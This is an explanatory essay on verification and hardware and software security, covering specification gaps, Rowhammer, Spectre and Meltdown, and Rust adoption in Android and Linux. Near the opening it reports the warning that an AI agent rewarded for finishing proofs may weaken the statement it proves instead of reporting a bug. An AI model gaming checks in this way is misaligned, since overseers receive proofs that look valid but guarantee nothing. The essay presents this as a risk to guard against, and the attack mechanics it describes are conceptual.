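As proofs take less work, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the effort that remains. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and describing programs accurately in mathematics. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in formal verification, so it gains if customers agree, but the 16-byte example clearly illustrates the point.

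The stronger specification allowed the program to keep only the first 16 bytes of a long name. If one user is called "maximilian-smith1" and another "maximilian-smith2", the buffer holds "maximilian-smith" for both. A server that identifies people by the buffer's contents could then let one of them into the other's account, even though the code meets its specification and the proof is valid.

Language models can make such mistakes without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave a model a deliberately wrong algebra step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model translated the statement into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

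In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several servers. Claude produced a description very close to the appendix of the research paper Etcd is based on. It passed every automatic check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Across the leading models in that benchmark, the descriptions were almost always grammatical but matched the real program only about 46 percent of the time. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving instead of reporting a bug.

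Engineers can remove that opportunity by separating the job of writing specifications from the job of writing proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging system Signal. One AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Other agents wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. The proofs cover secrecy and authentication, and include a guarantee that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. They apply to Signal's unmodified code as compiled for 64-bit ARM processors.

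The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is 0.4 percent of the total, but three times the length of seL4's C code. Leip expects the burden to shrink over time, because engineers can reuse a processor's description for every program that runs on it and need to write only a short new statement for each program.

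Reuse cannot settle whether a statement captures what people want. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, points out that the answer depends on how the software interacts with the outside world, which makes the problem hard to solve with better programming tools. Proposals to prove AI systems safe face the same difficulty.

The difficulty is smallest for memory errors. No user wants an XML library to write past the end of a buffer, so the same statement applies to all 123 libraries, and programmers had already written the tests that became theorems. The difficulty is greatest for what Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. They rarely cause a failure that automatic tools can detect. A website can let the wrong person log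 in, or have an SQL injection flaw, without ever crashing.

Proving that a library never crashes falls far short of proving it secure, but it rules out the kind of flaw behind the Morris worm, Slammer and Heartbleed. The proof remains valid as long as the code is unchanged and the assumptions hold, whereas a canary or a randomised address only makes the next exploit harder to write. When programmers change the library they need a new proof, which few projects could have produced at seL4's rate of four hours a line.

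## 2014–2026: Rowhammer and speculative execution expose flaws in old hardware designs

The proofs about seL4 and the 123 libraries depend on the assumptions that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it and that the processor runs only the instructions the program calls for. Researchers showed in 2014 and 2018 that both assumptions can fail on real machines. With Rowhammer, an attacker changes data in memory by repeatedly reading other data nearby. With Spectre and Meltdown, an attacker learns secrets from instructions that the processor started and then cancelled.

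The designs behind these flaws were decades old. DRAM, the standard type of main memory, went on sale in 1970, and IBM's Stretch computer of 1961 already ran some instructions early, based on a guess.

### Changing data by reading its neighbours

DRAM stores each bit in a cell, as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller, which passes the processor's requests to memory, refreshes every cell, normally once every 64 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows. To read any cell, the chip has to open its whole row, which engineers call an activation. It then has to close that row before opening another in the same part of the chip.

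Each activation of a row makes the cells in the rows on either side lose charge a little faster. If a program causes enough activations before the next refresh, some neighbouring cells lose so much charge that their bits flip.

Manufacturers made the problem worse by fitting more memory on each chip. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) explains that the cells became smaller and closer together with each new generation. The physics remained partly unclear for years. In *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, Mutlu (2026) identified mismatches between the accepted physical models and the bit flips measured in real chips, and presented simulations that match the measurements better.

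Kim, Daly and colleagues published the first detailed study of Rowhammer in June 2014 and later summarised it in *RowHammer* (2016). They tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and found errors in 110 of them. The oldest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 had errors.

In the most sensitive module, activating one row 139,000 times was enough to cause errors. The test equipment could activate a row every 55 nanoseconds, so it could reach that number in 7.6 milliseconds and perform more than a million activations between two refreshes. Errors disappeared when the researchers refreshed the memory every 8 milliseconds or waited more than 500 nanoseconds between activations. Those settings limit a row to about 145,000 and 128,000 activations between refreshes, respectively, close to the minimum found to cause errors.

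An ordinary program could also cause the errors. It alternated reads between two rows, clearing the data from the processor's cache each time so that the next read had to go to DRAM. On one Intel machine, this flipped more than 11,000 bits in a 2-gigabyte module. A program that read from only one row flipped none, because the controller kept that row open.

Memory makers could easily miss such errors in testing because a complete test of a module might take days or weeks, by Kim and colleagues' estimate. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that one conference rejected their study in 2013 and that two of the six reviewers at the next conference voted against it.

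### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

One flipped bit could turn the "isAdmin" value in the earlier example from false to true. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, two researchers connected with Google's Project Zero, chose a more general target, the page tables in which the operating system lists the parts of physical memory each program may use. Their attack program made the system fill much of the memory with the program's page tables, then hammered until a bit flipped in one of them. If the altered entry happened to point to another of the program's own page tables, the program could write its own permissions and reach all of physical memory.

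Later attackers did the same from JavaScript in a web page, from one cloud customer's virtual machine to another's, and on phones. None of these attacks required a mistake in the operating system's code.

### Cheap remedies and more sensitive chips

Computer makers could not replace the memory already in use, so most doubled the refresh rate. That still left time for about 580,000 activations between refreshes, four times as many as it took to flip a bit in the most sensitive module.

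Kim's team preferred a method called PARA. Each time a row closes, the controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability *p*, choosing between them at random. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh during *N* activations is

(1 − p/2)ᴺ

With *p* at 0.001, PARA slowed programs by an average of 0.2 percent. But bits in newer memory flipped after far fewer than 139,000 activations. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) reported flips after as few as 45,000 with the chips' built-in defences switched off, and Mutlu put the number for the most advanced unprotected chips at about 10,000. The table applies the formula to these three counts, assuming 55 nanoseconds per activation.

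| Activations to flip a bit | Time needed | Chance that PARA misses the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 139,000 | 7.6 ms | Less than 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 45,000 | 2.5 ms | About 1 in 6 billion |
| About 10,000 | 0.55 ms | About 1 in 150 |

If 10,000 activations are enough to flip a bit, an attacker could expect to succeed in about a tenth of a second. Restoring the original odds would require raising *p* to about 0.014, and if the slowdown grew in proportion, it would reach nearly 3 percent. The method still works, but each more sensitive generation of chips needs a higher *p*, which increases the slowdown.

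### "RowHammer-free" memory

Memory makers instead built a defence called target row refresh (TRR) into DDR4, the successor to DDR3. The chip monitors for rows that are activated unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The manufacturers advertised the new memory as free of Rowhammer but did not publish how TRR worked. Intel had put a similar defence in its memory controllers, but Frigo and colleagues found it mostly inactive in newer systems, presumably because Intel thought the new memory no longer needed it.

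Frigo's team tried every published attack on 42 recent DDR4 modules without flipping a bit. The researchers then found that some of the modules' defences could track only a few rows at once, so an attacker who hammered many rows, in some cases 19, could hammer some of them undetected. A fuzzer built on this idea flipped bits in 13 of the 42 modules and 5 of 13 phones. The three companies whose modules failed made over 95 percent of the world's DRAM.

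All these attacks hammered each chosen row equally often, which made the rows easier for TRR to detect. In *BLACKSMITH*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues varied when and how often they hammered each row, and in 2021 they flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules they tested. They judged the situation perhaps worse than when researchers first discovered Rowhammer.

DDR5 resisted Rowhammer for longer. Its version of TRR has far fewer gaps, spread over thousands of refreshes, so an attack program has to stay synchronized with the memory throughout. For *Phoenix* (2026), Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues wrote a program that detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits in all 15 modules they tested and gave them full control of an ordinary desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), published when the attack became public,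 reported that all the modules came from SK Hynix, so the test can't show how other manufacturers' DDR5 would do.

Graphics cards have the same weakness. In July 2025, after the first Rowhammer attack on one of its cards, Nvidia recommended error correction as a defence. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), researchers at the University of Toronto got past that defence a year later. The cards' error correction can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but it may mistake three flipped bits for one and change the wrong bit. In a day of hammering one part of a card's memory, the researchers caused 11 errors that the card detected and one that it miscorrected without warning. Each detected error stopped all work on the card until someone reset it, so an attacker could also use detected errors to disrupt other users. An attacker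 must be able to run a program on the card, as customers who share one can.

### Counting every activation

TRR fails because it tracks only some rows. According to *ARTA* (2026), JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added per-row activation counting (PRAC) to the DDR5 standard in April 2024. PRAC gives every row its own counter. When a counter reaches a limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which soon pauses its other requests so that the chip can refresh the rows at risk. Each pause lasts 350 nanoseconds, according to *Loaded Dice* (2026).

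The chip must update a counter at every activation, so PRAC slows a computer even when nobody is attacking it. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 8.4 percent. The researchers were proposing rival designs, so they had a reason to emphasise the slowdown. Companies had rejected software protections that caused slowdowns of more than 5 to 10 percent, and PRAC falls within that range if the figure is about right.

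PRAC is optional in DDR5, and Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* noted that current DDR5 systems did not support it. Modules without it may stay in use for another decade. In October 2026 AMD slowed DDR5 memory as a precaution against Rowhammer, annoying some users. Antipov (2026) noted in the Russian news report *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that nobody had recorded a real attack.

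The lack of recorded Rowhammer attacks outside research helps to explain why memory makers have chosen cheap defences. Every successful attack described here was a researcher's demonstration, while criminals could get into most companies through an SQL injection flaw or a stolen password. Criminal attacks may have gone undetected, though, because a flipped bit leaves little evidence of its cause.

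### Why processors guess

Main memory is much slower than a processor, which may wait a hundred nanoseconds for one value. To reduce the waiting, processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. They also use speculative execution, which means running instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them.

The two can combine to reveal a secret. Suppose a records clerk keeps recently requested files on the desk because the archive is a long walk away. A visitor asks for a restricted file. While a supervisor checks whether the visitor may see it, the clerk opens it to save time, finds that it refers to public file 42, and fetches that too. The supervisor refuses the request, and the clerk tells the visitor nothing. The visitor then asks for public files one at a time. File 42 arrives at once because it is already on the desk, so the visitor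 learns that the restricted file contains the number 42.

### Spectre in four steps

*Spectre Attacks* (2018) described two main variants, both made public in January 2018. Variant 1 works on code that looks correct:

```
if i < 16:
    value = buffer[i]
    x = table[value * 4096]
```

The program checks that position `i` lies within a 16-byte buffer, reads the byte there, and uses that byte to choose a place in a table. An attacker who controls `i` cannot read outside the buffer by ordinary means.

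1. **Training.** The attacker runs the code many times with values of `i` below 16. The processor keeps a record of how such checks turn out, and starts to predict that this one will succeed.
2. **Reading out of bounds.** The attacker supplies a much larger `i`, chosen so that `buffer[i]` is a secret byte elsewhere in memory. If the processor has to wait for the data it needs for the check, it continues on its prediction and reads the secret.
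3. **Leaving a trace.** Still speculating, it uses the secret to read from the table. If the secret is 42, it loads the table's entry for 42 into the cache. The check then fails and the processor cancels the work, restoring `value` and `x`, but it doesn't remove the entry from the cache.
4. **Timing.** The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible entries. The entry for 42 comes back much faster than the rest.

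The attacker then repeats this for the next byte. The factor of 4,096 spaces the entries far enough apart that loading one doesn't bring in its neighbours. An attacker who cannot read the table directly can often detect by other means which part of the cache changed.

This is an over-read like Heartbleed, except that the program contains the length check OpenSSL lacked. A memory-safe language adds the same kind of check to each access, so rewriting the code in Rust would not remove the problem. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) notes that speculative attacks can reach code that should be unreachable and can leak any secret the victim program can address. Such secrets could include a stack canary or the randomised address of a library.

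Variant 2 targets indirect jumps, where the processor predicts a destination rather than the result of a check. The attacker trains the processor to predict the address of a useful fragment of the victim's code. The processor runs the fragment only speculatively, but long enough to leave a trace. The method resembles Shacham's return-oriented programming, but it doesn't overwrite a return address.

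The *Spectre* team also ran the attack from JavaScript, so a web page could read private data from the browser displaying it. Operating systems are especially valuable targets because they can usually address all of the machine's memory. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) looked for operating system code that such attacks could exploit.

### Meltdown

Meltdown became public at the same time and also leaves a trace in the cache, but it doesn't need a mistrained check or suitable code in the victim. The attacker's own program tries to read the operating system's memory. Many Intel processors fetched the data and let the next few instructions use it before enforcing the ban on reading it. By the time the processor stopped the program, the secret had determined which entry was in the cache.

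This made Meltdown easier both to exploit and to fix. Operating systems began removing nearly all of their own memory from a program's page table while the program was running, so the program could no longer use Meltdown to read that memory. Intel later changed its processors so that the forbidden data never reached other instructions. Spectre has no comparable single fix, because mispredictions are a normal part of speculative execution and almost any program can contain code that an attacker can use.

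### The warnings before 2018

*The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (Sibert, Porras and Lindell, 1995) examined Intel's processors for use in secure systems. It listed errors in particular models and design features that could cause security problems. It criticized evaluators for examining hardware protection far less closely than software, which became harder to justify as processors grew more complex. It also warned that two programs could pass secrets to each other through cache timing.

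In a 1996 mailing-list post, *Re: trusting the processor chip*, a reader of the paper recalled that fewer bug reports had been published for each new processor, and none for the Pentium. According to the reader, Sibert and colleagues wondered whether the manufacturer now treated such reports as confidential.

They did not predict Spectre. The timing attack they described uses a program written to send information to another program, whereas Spectre makes a program leak information when it was not written to leak it. Intel's first x86 processor with extensive speculative execution, the Pentium Pro, came out six months after the paper.

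Over the next two decades, specialists learned more about side channels, which leak information through some effect of a computation, such as the time it takes, instead of through its output. Paul Kocher, later one of the discoverers of Spectre, showed in 1996 that timing could reveal cryptographic keys. Others recovered keys through the cache in 2005. Chip makers mostly treated side channels as a problem for people who wrote cryptographic software, and kept making processors speculate more aggressively because customers bought faster ones.

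As a defence, browser makers made JavaScript's clocks deliberately imprecise in 2018. Digital had done the same much earlier in its cancelled VAX security kernel, so that programs could not time one another accurately.

### What the fixes cost

The slowdown from the new protections depends heavily on what a computer is doing. Intel reported in January 2018 that common server calculations ran up to 2 percent slower, while one storage test ran 25 percent slower. Programs that often call the operating system slow down most, because the computer has to switch page tables or clear its predictions each time. Google's Chrome began running each website in a separate process, which limited what a malicious page could read but used 10 to 13 percent more memory.

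Some fixes also stopped working. Google's engineers had protected programs against variant 2 by replacing indirect jumps with a sequence ending in a return instruction, because they thought attackers couldn't easily mistrain the processor's predictions for returns. In 2022 the Retbleed attack did so on some AMD and Intel processors. The researchers who found it measured slowdowns of 14 to 39 percent from the patches against it.

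Other researchers kept finding new attacks. The table lists some of the best known.

| Made public | Attack | Separation that failed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Foreshadow | Between Intel's protected "enclaves" and the rest of the computer |
| May 2019 | ZombieLoad, RIDL | Between programs on the same Intel processor core |
| July 2022 | Retbleed | Between a program and the operating system |
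| August 2023 | Downfall | Between programs on the same Intel processor core |
| September 2025 | VMScape | Between a cloud customer's virtual machine and the software that runs it |

In August 2026 two researchers at MIT got past newer protections from both Intel and AMD. According to *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026), they exploited the few nanoseconds between when the processor cleans up its predictions and when it uses them, and read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. Karger and Schell had exploited a similar gap in Multics, between checking an address and using it.

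A month later the Dutch group VUSec published Branch Target Reuse, an attack that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets just-in-time compilers, which turn scripts into machine code while a program runs (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). Underhill (2026) reports in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* that it can recover a Linux administrator's scrambled password. In November, *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) described three more side channels in recent AMD server processors.

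Designers of new processors have repeated the mistake. Researchers in Germany and Belgium found that three commercial processors using the open RISC-V design were vulnerable to every major Spectre variant, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). They read the operating system's memory on one of the processors at 338 bytes per second. At that speed, an attacker would need more than a month to copy a gigabyte but a tenth of a second to copy a 32-byte key at a known location.

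### What the specifications left out

When Spectre and Meltdown became public, Intel objected to reports that called them bugs. The objection was reasonable in a narrow sense, because the affected processors produced the results that their manuals define for each instruction. The manuals do not define how long an instruction takes or what remains in the cache. For decades this omission was useful, because designers could add caches and speculation without breaking existing programs.

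Rowhammer fits this explanation less well. Memory that changes a bit without a write has failed at its basic task, so buyers could fairly call it defective even if the standards allowed the accesses that caused the change. The standards set the refresh rate and the minimum time between activations, and an attacker can stay within both. They originally set no limit on how often a program could activate one row. From about 2014, modules could include such a limit in their specifications, but most of the 42 that Frigo's team tested listed it as "unlimited".

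Intel and AMD encrypt the memory of some cloud customers' virtual machines so that even the cloud company can't read it. To support large amounts of memory, they deliberately left out a check that the data is the most recent version. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory and discards selected writes to memory. The processor then decrypts old data correctly and treats it as new. The attacker needs physical access to the server, but the encryption is supposed to protect against data centre owners and employees, who have that access.

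### Proofs about an idealised processor

Proofs about verified software assume that the hardware works correctly, and Rowhammer makes that assumption false. If an attacker uses it to flip a bit in the memory of the verified kernel seL4, the kernel's correctness proof no longer applies to that machine. Memory that resists Rowhammer would restore the guarantee without any change to the proof.

Spectre leaves the theorem true. A proof checker would accept a proof that the three-line program above never uses a byte from outside its buffer, because every out-of-bounds read belongs to work that the processor cancels. The mathematical description of the processor omits cancelled work, the cache and the clock. The proof that a library never crashes therefore still holds on a chip vulnerable to Spectre, but it does not guarantee that a secret in the library's memory stays private.

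Engineers can write a stronger specification. It lists everything an attacker could observe, such as which addresses the program reads, including during speculation, and requires the list to be the same for any two secrets *s* and *t*:

observations(program, s) = observations(program, t)

The three-line program fails this test because where it reads in the table depends on the secret. A programmer could fix it by setting `i` to zero whenever it is out of bounds, using arithmetic that the processor does not predict.

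To prove such a statement, engineers need to know what the processor may do speculatively and what traces that leaves. Manufacturers treat many of these details as trade secrets and change them with each model. Soon after Spectre, Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project and two colleagues argued that manufacturers should guarantee a way for operating systems to clear or divide up every shared part of the processor that could leak information through timing. Without that guarantee, a proof about timing covers only the leaks researchers have already described.

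## 2019–2026: the 70 percent reports and the move to memory-safe languages

Spectre and Rowhammer affect programs in any language, but in 2019 the largest software makers were still mostly fixing ordinary memory errors in C and C++. Twenty years of canaries, randomised addresses and fuzzing had made these errors harder to exploit but had not made them rare. Microsoft and Google then published figures on how many of their vulnerabilities were memory errors, and argued for switching to memory-safe languages.

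### Where the figure came from

In February 2019 Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, told a conference that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory errors. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) explains that the figure covers vulnerabilities of any severity that received a CVE number. According to Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety*, the share had stayed near 70 percent for 12 years.

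In May 2020 the Chromium project, which develops the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, also found that about 70 percent of its serious vulnerabilities were memory errors. Half of those were uses of freed memory. Its engineers had examined 912 vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical, that had affected the version of the browser most people use.

Google counts the Android vulnerabilities rated high or critical in its security bulletin, whether outsiders or its own staff found them. Memory errors made up 76 percent of these in 2019, according to Google (2024).

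| Products | Vulnerabilities counted | Years | Severity | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Those with a CVE number | 2006–2019 | All | About 70% each year |
| Chrome | 912 in the Stable version | 2015–2020 | High and critical | About 70% |
| Android | Those in the security bulletin | 2019 | High and critical | 76% |

The share of vulnerabilities attributed to memory errors depends on which software and which severity levels are counted. In later slides, Miller (2020) listed outside estimates of about 60 percent for Chrome and 90 percent for Android. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that memory errors made up 36 percent of all vulnerabilities in Android's 2022 bulletins but 86 percent of the critical ones.

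All these products are written largely in C and C++, so the 70 percent figure doesn't apply to software in general. A typical web application has far more trouble with injection flaws than with memory-safety bugs.

### Why a share can mislead

Suppose a company fixes 1,000 vulnerabilities a year, of which 700 are memory errors. If it cuts the memory errors to 60 and still has 300 others, their share falls from 70 to 17 percent. The share also falls to 17 percent if memory errors stay at 700 and the others rise from 300 to 3,500. The company's customers would be safer in the first case and worse off in the second.

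The numbers in Miller's chart add up to about 130 Microsoft vulnerabilities in 2006, of which roughly 90 were memory errors, and about 670 in 2019, of which roughly 450 were memory errors. The share barely moved, but the number of memory errors rose fivefold, probably in part because Microsoft had more code and more people were searching it. The mix of errors also changed. Stack corruption, the kind of error in the 24-byte example, fell from 31 cases to 11, while uses of freed memory rose from 10 to 98.

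### How Rust prevents memory errors

Microsoft's engineers already used C#, a memory-safe language, for many applications. But C#, like Java and Go, reclaims memory with a garbage collector, extra code that runs alongside the program. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) says that this overhead is usually unacceptable in operating system cores and similar software. Microsoft therefore turned to Rust, developed by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Rust reached version 1.0 in 2015. Its compiler works out, before the program runs, when most of the program's memory can be reclaimed.

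Rust's main rule, ownership, is that each value in memory has exactly one owner, a variable. When that variable goes out of use, for example because its function has ended, the program frees the memory. If the programmer assigns the value to another variable, ownership moves there, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. This prevents two parts of a program from both freeing the same block.

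Other code can borrow a value through a reference without becoming its owner. The compiler works out how long each reference stays in use and rejects the program if the value could disappear first:

```
let name = String::from("alice");
let borrowed = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{}", borrowed);
```

The third line frees the name, and the fourth would then read it through the old reference. A C compiler accepts the equivalent program. The Rust compiler reports an error because `name` is still borrowed when the third line frees it.

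In the chat server described earlier, a list kept a pointer to a user's record after the server had freed that record. A Rust programmer could not store an ordinary reference in that list. One alternative is a counted reference, which keeps the record in memory until every part of the program using it has finished with it.

Rust also lets a program have either several references that only read a value or one reference that can change it, but not both at once. Microsoft gives a 2017 flaw in its Edge browser as an example of what this rule prevents. The browser took a pointer to a buffer, then ran a step that could execute more of a web page's script. The script could free the buffer, and the browser then used the old pointer. The compiler would reject a direct equivalent in ordinary Rust, because the buffer could change while another part of the program was still reading it. The same rule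 stops two threads from changing the same data at once.

Rust handles spatial errors mostly by checking bounds as the program runs. In another Edge flaw, the program correctly checked a position in a string, but the next line could change the string's size, and a later copy wrote outside the string. Rust would have caught the error by comparing the position with the string's current length just before writing.

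These rules don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Laramore and colleagues note that the rules also don't cover integer overflow in finished programs, where a number that grows too large wraps around to a small one. If a program then uses that number as a position in an array, it may read the wrong element, but the bounds check still stops it from reading outside the array.

### What unsafe code permits

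Some necessary operations are beyond what the compiler can check. A driver, for instance, may have to write to an address that controls a piece of hardware. Rust allows this in code marked as unsafe. Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Security Risks in the Rust Ecosystem*, list the five things such code may do:

- follow a raw pointer, which the compiler does not track
- call a function marked as unsafe
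- use a global variable that can change
- read a union, a piece of memory that may hold one of several types of data
- declare that a type obeys a rule the compiler can't verify

Rust's other checks stay on inside an unsafe block, so ordinary references and arrays there still get the usual protection. Reviewers can also concentrate on the few passages marked unsafe. Android's Rust code for ultra-wideband radio contained two uses of unsafe code when Google described it in 2022, and the extra attention to them helped engineers notice a possible race between threads.

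An error's effects can reach beyond the block marked unsafe, because unsafe code often relies on assumptions about the code around it. Zheng and colleagues collected 433 vulnerabilities in publicly shared Rust packages and found that nearly two-thirds were memory or concurrency errors. About 95 percent of the affected functions were nominally safe, although 41.5 percent of those contained an unsafe block. Reviewers should therefore read more than the unsafe blocks. These percentages describe only code with known vulnerabilities, so they don't show that memory errors are common in Rust. The memory-safety guarantee also depends on the tools, and AI systems later found a bug in the Rust compiler as well as a flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor.

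### Why new code comes first

Android's guide for developers says that C, C++ and assembly language make up more than 70 percent of the platform's code and that rewriting all of it in Rust isn't feasible. Google's engineers left most old code alone and began writing new code in memory-safe languages. They had noticed that memory errors were concentrated in new or recently changed code. Older code had fewer per line because people had already found and fixed many of them.

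If people find and fix half of the remaining errors in every period of *h* years, and nobody adds any, then *N₀* errors shrink after *t* years to

N(t) = N₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

If hidden errors have a half-life of three years, 1,000 of them become 500 after three years and 250 after six, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

The number of errors doesn't fall if programmers keep adding them at the same rate. At this half-life, about 231 new errors a year would hold the total at 1,000. The table compares that case with two others.

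| Years from now | New unsafe code as before | Half as much | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 750 | 500 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 625 | 250 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 563 | 125 |

A company could instead rewrite a fifth of its old code at once and keep writing new code in C++. That would remove about 200 errors if they were evenly spread, but the total would then climb back towards 1,000.

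Google simulated a more realistic case, in which the codebase doubled every six years and developers took ten years to move new code to memory-safe languages. By the end of the simulation, the number of memory vulnerabilities had fallen sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure is based on a study of open-source software and the higher one on Android and Chromium. At these rates, the number of vulnerabilities per line halves about every 2.8 and 1.7 years, respectively.

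The decline continues only while people search the code, fix it and install the fixes, so it stops in an abandoned program. The formula also holds only if the remaining errors are as easy to find as the earlier ones. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a Chrome vulnerability that survived for more than 13 years. With a three-year half-life, about 5 percent of flaws should last that long, so the case fits the model, but if there were many flaws to begin with, 5 percent still leaves many for an attacker to exploit.

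### Android from 2019 to 2025

Android's developers began moving to memory-safe languages around 2019, at first mainly Java and Kotlin, and added Rust in Android 12. Android 13, released in 2022, contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust and was the first release in which most of the new code was in a memory-safe language. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the platform had roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and Google's own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

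For three of these years, Google has published both the number of memory vulnerabilities and their share of the total, which is enough to calculate the number of other vulnerabilities.

| Year | Memory vulnerabilities | Share of total | Other vulnerabilities (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | About 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | About 150 |
| 2024 | 36 | 24% | About 114 |

The 2024 number is a projection from the 27 vulnerabilities reported by September. In 2025 the share fell below 20 percent.

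Memory errors' share of vulnerabilities fell partly because the number of other vulnerabilities rose. If there had still been only 70 others in 2024, memory errors would have made up 34 percent of the total instead of 24. But the share also fell because the number of memory vulnerabilities dropped by 84 percent.

The total number of vulnerabilities in Android's bulletins changed much less, staying at around 20 a month from 2019 to 2022. Android users still benefited, because memory errors tend to be more harmful than other flaws. In 2022, memory errors accounted for 89 percent of remotely exploitable vulnerabilities. A typical flaw in the permission system exposes one kind of information to an app already on the phone, whereas a memory error may give an attacker access to everything the vulnerable program can reach.

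While adopting Rust and other safe languages, Google also expanded its fuzzing and put a hardened memory allocator on phones. It argues that other projects adopted similar tools without seeing such a large shift, which is reasonable evidence that the languages mattered but not a controlled comparison. The speed of the fall suggests that several things helped. The count fell from 223 to 36 in five years, halving every 1.9 years, even though developers were still adding C++. That is close to the fastest decay possible given Google's figures for how long vulnerabilities last. Google said the results were better than its simulation and that its work on old code may be one reason.

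### Testing the thousandfold claim

Vander Stoep, an engineer on Android's security team, estimated that Rust code in Android had 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in 5 million lines. The flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have blocked an exploit, because it surrounds large blocks with guard pages, areas of memory that crash a program that touches them.

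One flaw is a small sample, but chance can't explain a difference this large. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a count of one is consistent with an underlying average of up to 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines.

Android's Rust code is harder to compare with its C and C++ code. The C and C++ figure comes from Android's history, so it includes flaws that took many years to find. In 2022 Google said that many of its C and C++ components had more than one vulnerability per thousand lines, and named media, Bluetooth and short-range radio. These components handle data from outsiders, so the average across all of Android's C++ might be lower. Much of the Rust code is only a few years old. If its flaws have half-lives of 1.7 to 2.8 years, researchers would have found only about 40 to 55 percent of them after two years. Its developers also started with better tools and tests than the people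 who wrote Android's early media code. A fairer test would compare Rust and C++ components of the same age and purpose.

Another flaw appeared a month after Vander Stoep's article. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes a race between threads in the Rust version of Binder, the part of the Linux kernel that Android programs use to communicate. The programmer had written a comment explaining why an unsafe operation was safe, but the explanation was wrong.

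Rust's advantage remains large even under unfavourable assumptions. If the Binder flaw counts, and the two known flaws are only a fifth of those in Android's Rust, there would be 10 in 5 million lines, or 2 per million. If ordinary C++ has 100 per million, a tenth of the density Google reports, that is still 50 times Rust's density. Google's evidence therefore strongly supports Rust, but it isn't precise enough to establish a thousandfold difference.

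### Rust in Linux

Linux adopted Rust much more slowly. In April 2025 the kernel had about 34 million lines of C and 25,000 of Rust, according to Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*. The kernel's developers had accepted Rust as an experiment and reserved the right to remove it.

Some Linux maintainers objected to maintaining code in two languages. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported one dispute in early 2025 over the code that lets devices read and write memory directly. A Rust developer proposed a module that would let Rust drivers use this code. Christoph Hellwig, who works on the C code, refused with the message "No rust code in kernel/dma, please", although the module was in a different directory. Without such modules, developers could not write many kinds of drivers in Rust.

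The senior maintainers ended the experiment in December 2025 and kept Rust in the Linux kernel. LWN's *Leading items* reports that the amount of Rust in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year and that millions of Android phones were running some of it. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, said his part of the kernel was about a year away from refusing new drivers in C.

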